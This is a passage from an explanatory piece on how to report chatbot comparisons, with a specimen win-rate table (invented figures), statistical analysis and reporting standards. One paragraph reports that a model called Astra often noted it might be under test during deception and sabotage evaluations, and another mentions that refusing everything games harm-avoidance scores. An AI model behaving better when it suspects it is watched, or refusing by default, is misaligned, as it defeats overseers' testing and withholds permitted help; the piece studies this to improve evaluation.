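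### A specimen report

Suppose a team tunes a chatbot and compares it with the previous version on 2,000 prompts, 500 in each of four categories chosen in advance. The report names the exact version of both models and of the judge, and prints the judge's instructions. Its main table, with invented figures, might look like this:

| | Writing | Advice | Programming | Health | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
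| Wins | 310 | 290 | 260 | 220 | 1,080 |
| Ties | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 160 |
| Losses | 150 | 170 | 180 | 260 | 760 |
| Win rate | 66% | 62% | 58% | 46% | 58% |
| Correct answers, old → new | – | – | 365 → 390 | 430 → 405 | – |
| Repaired answers | – | – | 60 | 15 | – |
| Broken answers | – | – | 35 | 40 | – |
| Severe failures, old → new | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 8 | 4 → 11 |
| Median words, old → new | 310 → 390 | 240 → 330 | 280 → 290 | 260 → 350 | 270 → 340 |

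The margin of error is about 4.4 points for each category and 2.2 points for the overall win rate. The judge therefore clearly prefers the new model overall and in the first three categories.

The new model's true win rate on health could plausibly be anywhere from 41.6% to 50.4%, so the measured 46% is not clearly a loss. It also doesn't establish that the judge prefers neither model on health, since a true rate of 42% would fit the data as well as 50%. The table does show that the new model does worse on health than on programming, the next lowest category, by 12 points with a margin of error of about 6.

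Checking answers against the correct ones shows that the new model is less accurate on health questions, even though the judge had no clear preference between the models. The update corrected 15 wrong answers and made 40 correct ones wrong. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 1,000 tests.

Severe failures rose from 4 to 11, an increase of 175%, or 0.35 percentage points. Whether this could be chance depends on which prompts failed. If the two models failed on different prompts, the update fixed 4 failures and caused 11, and chance would produce a difference that large about 12% of the time. If 3 of the old failures recurred, the update fixed only 1 and caused 8, and the probability drops to 4%. The totals are the same either way, so the report should say how many failures recurred. The team can also have both models answer each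 affected prompt twenty more times. Whatever the statistical result, the team can read all the original failed answers in an afternoon, since there are at most 15.

The report should check the effect of length separately, because the new answers are longer in every category. Suppose the two answers differed in length by less than 10% in 600 pairs, and the new model's win rate in those pairs was 53%, with a margin of 4 points. Much of its overall advantage might then come from length. This result would only be a warning sign, because prompts that lead to answers of similar length may differ from the rest in other ways.

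If half of a company's prompts were about health and the rest were spread evenly over the other three categories, the expected win rate would be 54%, not 58%. A health service should keep the old model until the team finds out why the new one makes more mistakes.

The report should also include example conversations, chosen by a rule the team sets before seeing the results. The team could print every severe failure by either model, then use a random-number generator to pick five wins, five losses and five ties from each category, which gives 60 pairs of answers besides the severe failures. Without such a rule, the team could illustrate a 58% win rate with only the best answers, and readers couldn't tell.

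### Objections to detailed reporting

People who choose between models often need an overall score, because a developer who has trained thirty versions cannot study thirty tables. The report should publish the separate results with that score, since even a yes-or-no decision about a launch can depend on several of them. For example, a company might require a win rate above 52% and no increase in severe failures. For readers with little time, a short summary can link to the full results, as in Reuel and colleagues' system.

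More categories also mean more false alarms. If a model has not really changed and a researcher tests twenty independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparently significant change is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Burnell and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of comparisons and, where possible, choosing the important features in advance. For twenty comparisons, the simplest correction divides the significance threshold by twenty. This reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5% but increases the risk of missing real declines. With 500 prompts in a category, a win rate below about 45.6% counts as a loss at the usual threshold, but after the correction it must be below about 43.2%.

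For serious risks, it is better to treat a surprising result as a reason to test again. If the model has not changed, an apparent decline has only a 2.5% chance of recurring on a fresh set of prompts. A false alarm then leads to one more test, which is usually much less harmful than overlooking a real decline in answers about medicines.

Researchers can also choose categories that make their model look better. If the team in the specimen report merged health with general advice, the combined win rate would be a respectable 54%. Publishing the categories before the test or using the ones supplied with a benchmark makes this harder. Item-level results are the strongest protection because anyone can regroup them. These results don't cover topics the team never tested, so readers should also check which prompts are missing.

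Cost is a weaker objection to publishing results than to collecting them. The evaluation has already produced the answers and verdicts, so releasing them mainly requires converting, checking and uploading files, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out. Extra judging is also cheap. At Arena-Hard's price, comparing 2,000 pairs of answers in both orders would cost about $80. Labelling behaviours and checking facts by hand are much more expensive. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers must weigh this expense against the harm a failure could do.

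They also mention less respectable reasons for withholding data, including researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. Funders could require researchers to release item-level results, and giving each set of results its own identifier would let its creators get credit when others use it.

The objection about training data is more serious. If developers train on published test items, later scores will be too high. The OpenEval paper replies that a public list of items also helps developers filter them out and helps outsiders investigate suspicious scores. That reply relies on developers wanting to filter, but the paper also suggests measures that don't, such as keeping some items secret, giving access only to verified researchers and delaying publication. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts are already public, so publishing a new model's answers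 to them adds little risk. Where the prompts must stay secret, a team can still publish a table with a code for each prompt, its category, the verdict and the length of both answers, which is enough to check most of the specimen report.

Developers can game separate measures too. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for avoiding harmful help. Reporting opposite errors together exposes this. OpenAI, for example, reports how safely a model handles harmful requests alongside how helpful it is with legitimate ones. OpenAI also wrote some of Astra's tests after training finished, so it could not have trained the model on them.

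New tests do not help if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better than usual. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way. If researchers can read the model's reasoning, a detailed report should therefore state how often it mentions a possible test. Any single measure is also hard to trust because it can be gamed. For example, a developer can raise a win rate just by asking the model for more detail.

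### A minimum for papers and more for releases

A small team testing a new training method cannot do everything that a company should do before giving a model to millions of people.

| | Any paper that reports a win rate | A decision to release a model |
|---|---|---|
| What was compared | Exact versions of both models and the judge | The version users will get, with its system prompt |
| Preference | Wins, ties, losses and margin of error | The same, weighted by expected use |
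| Breakdown | The benchmark's own categories | Categories for each important use and group of users |
| Length | Average length of both models' answers | The same |
| Behaviour | Every behaviour the method is meant to improve, and one test with known answers | A broad behaviour profile, with limits set in advance |
| Severe failures | Any found, and how many answers people read | Large realistic tests and deliberate searches for failures |
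| Evidence | A file with the result for every prompt | The same for internal reviewers and outside auditors |

The team already has the figures for most of the middle column, but measuring behaviour requires new experiments. If a method is meant to make models safer or more accurate, the paper should measure safety or accuracy. Otherwise its win rate is evidence about something other than the method's goal. Medical papers have a similar minimum requirement to publish every component of a composite outcome.

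A release decision needs much larger tests because the worst failures are rare. At the rates in OpenAI's coding simulation, a test with 2,000 tasks would have produced about three serious cases from GPT-5.6 Sol and one from Astra, too few to tell the models apart. With more than 54,000 tasks, the difference was much too large to be due to chance.

A company also has to set the limits early, because once a launch date is near and users like the new model, it can find a reason to excuse almost any decline. If it has already written down how many severe failures would rule out a launch, it must either stop the launch or explain why it changed the limit.
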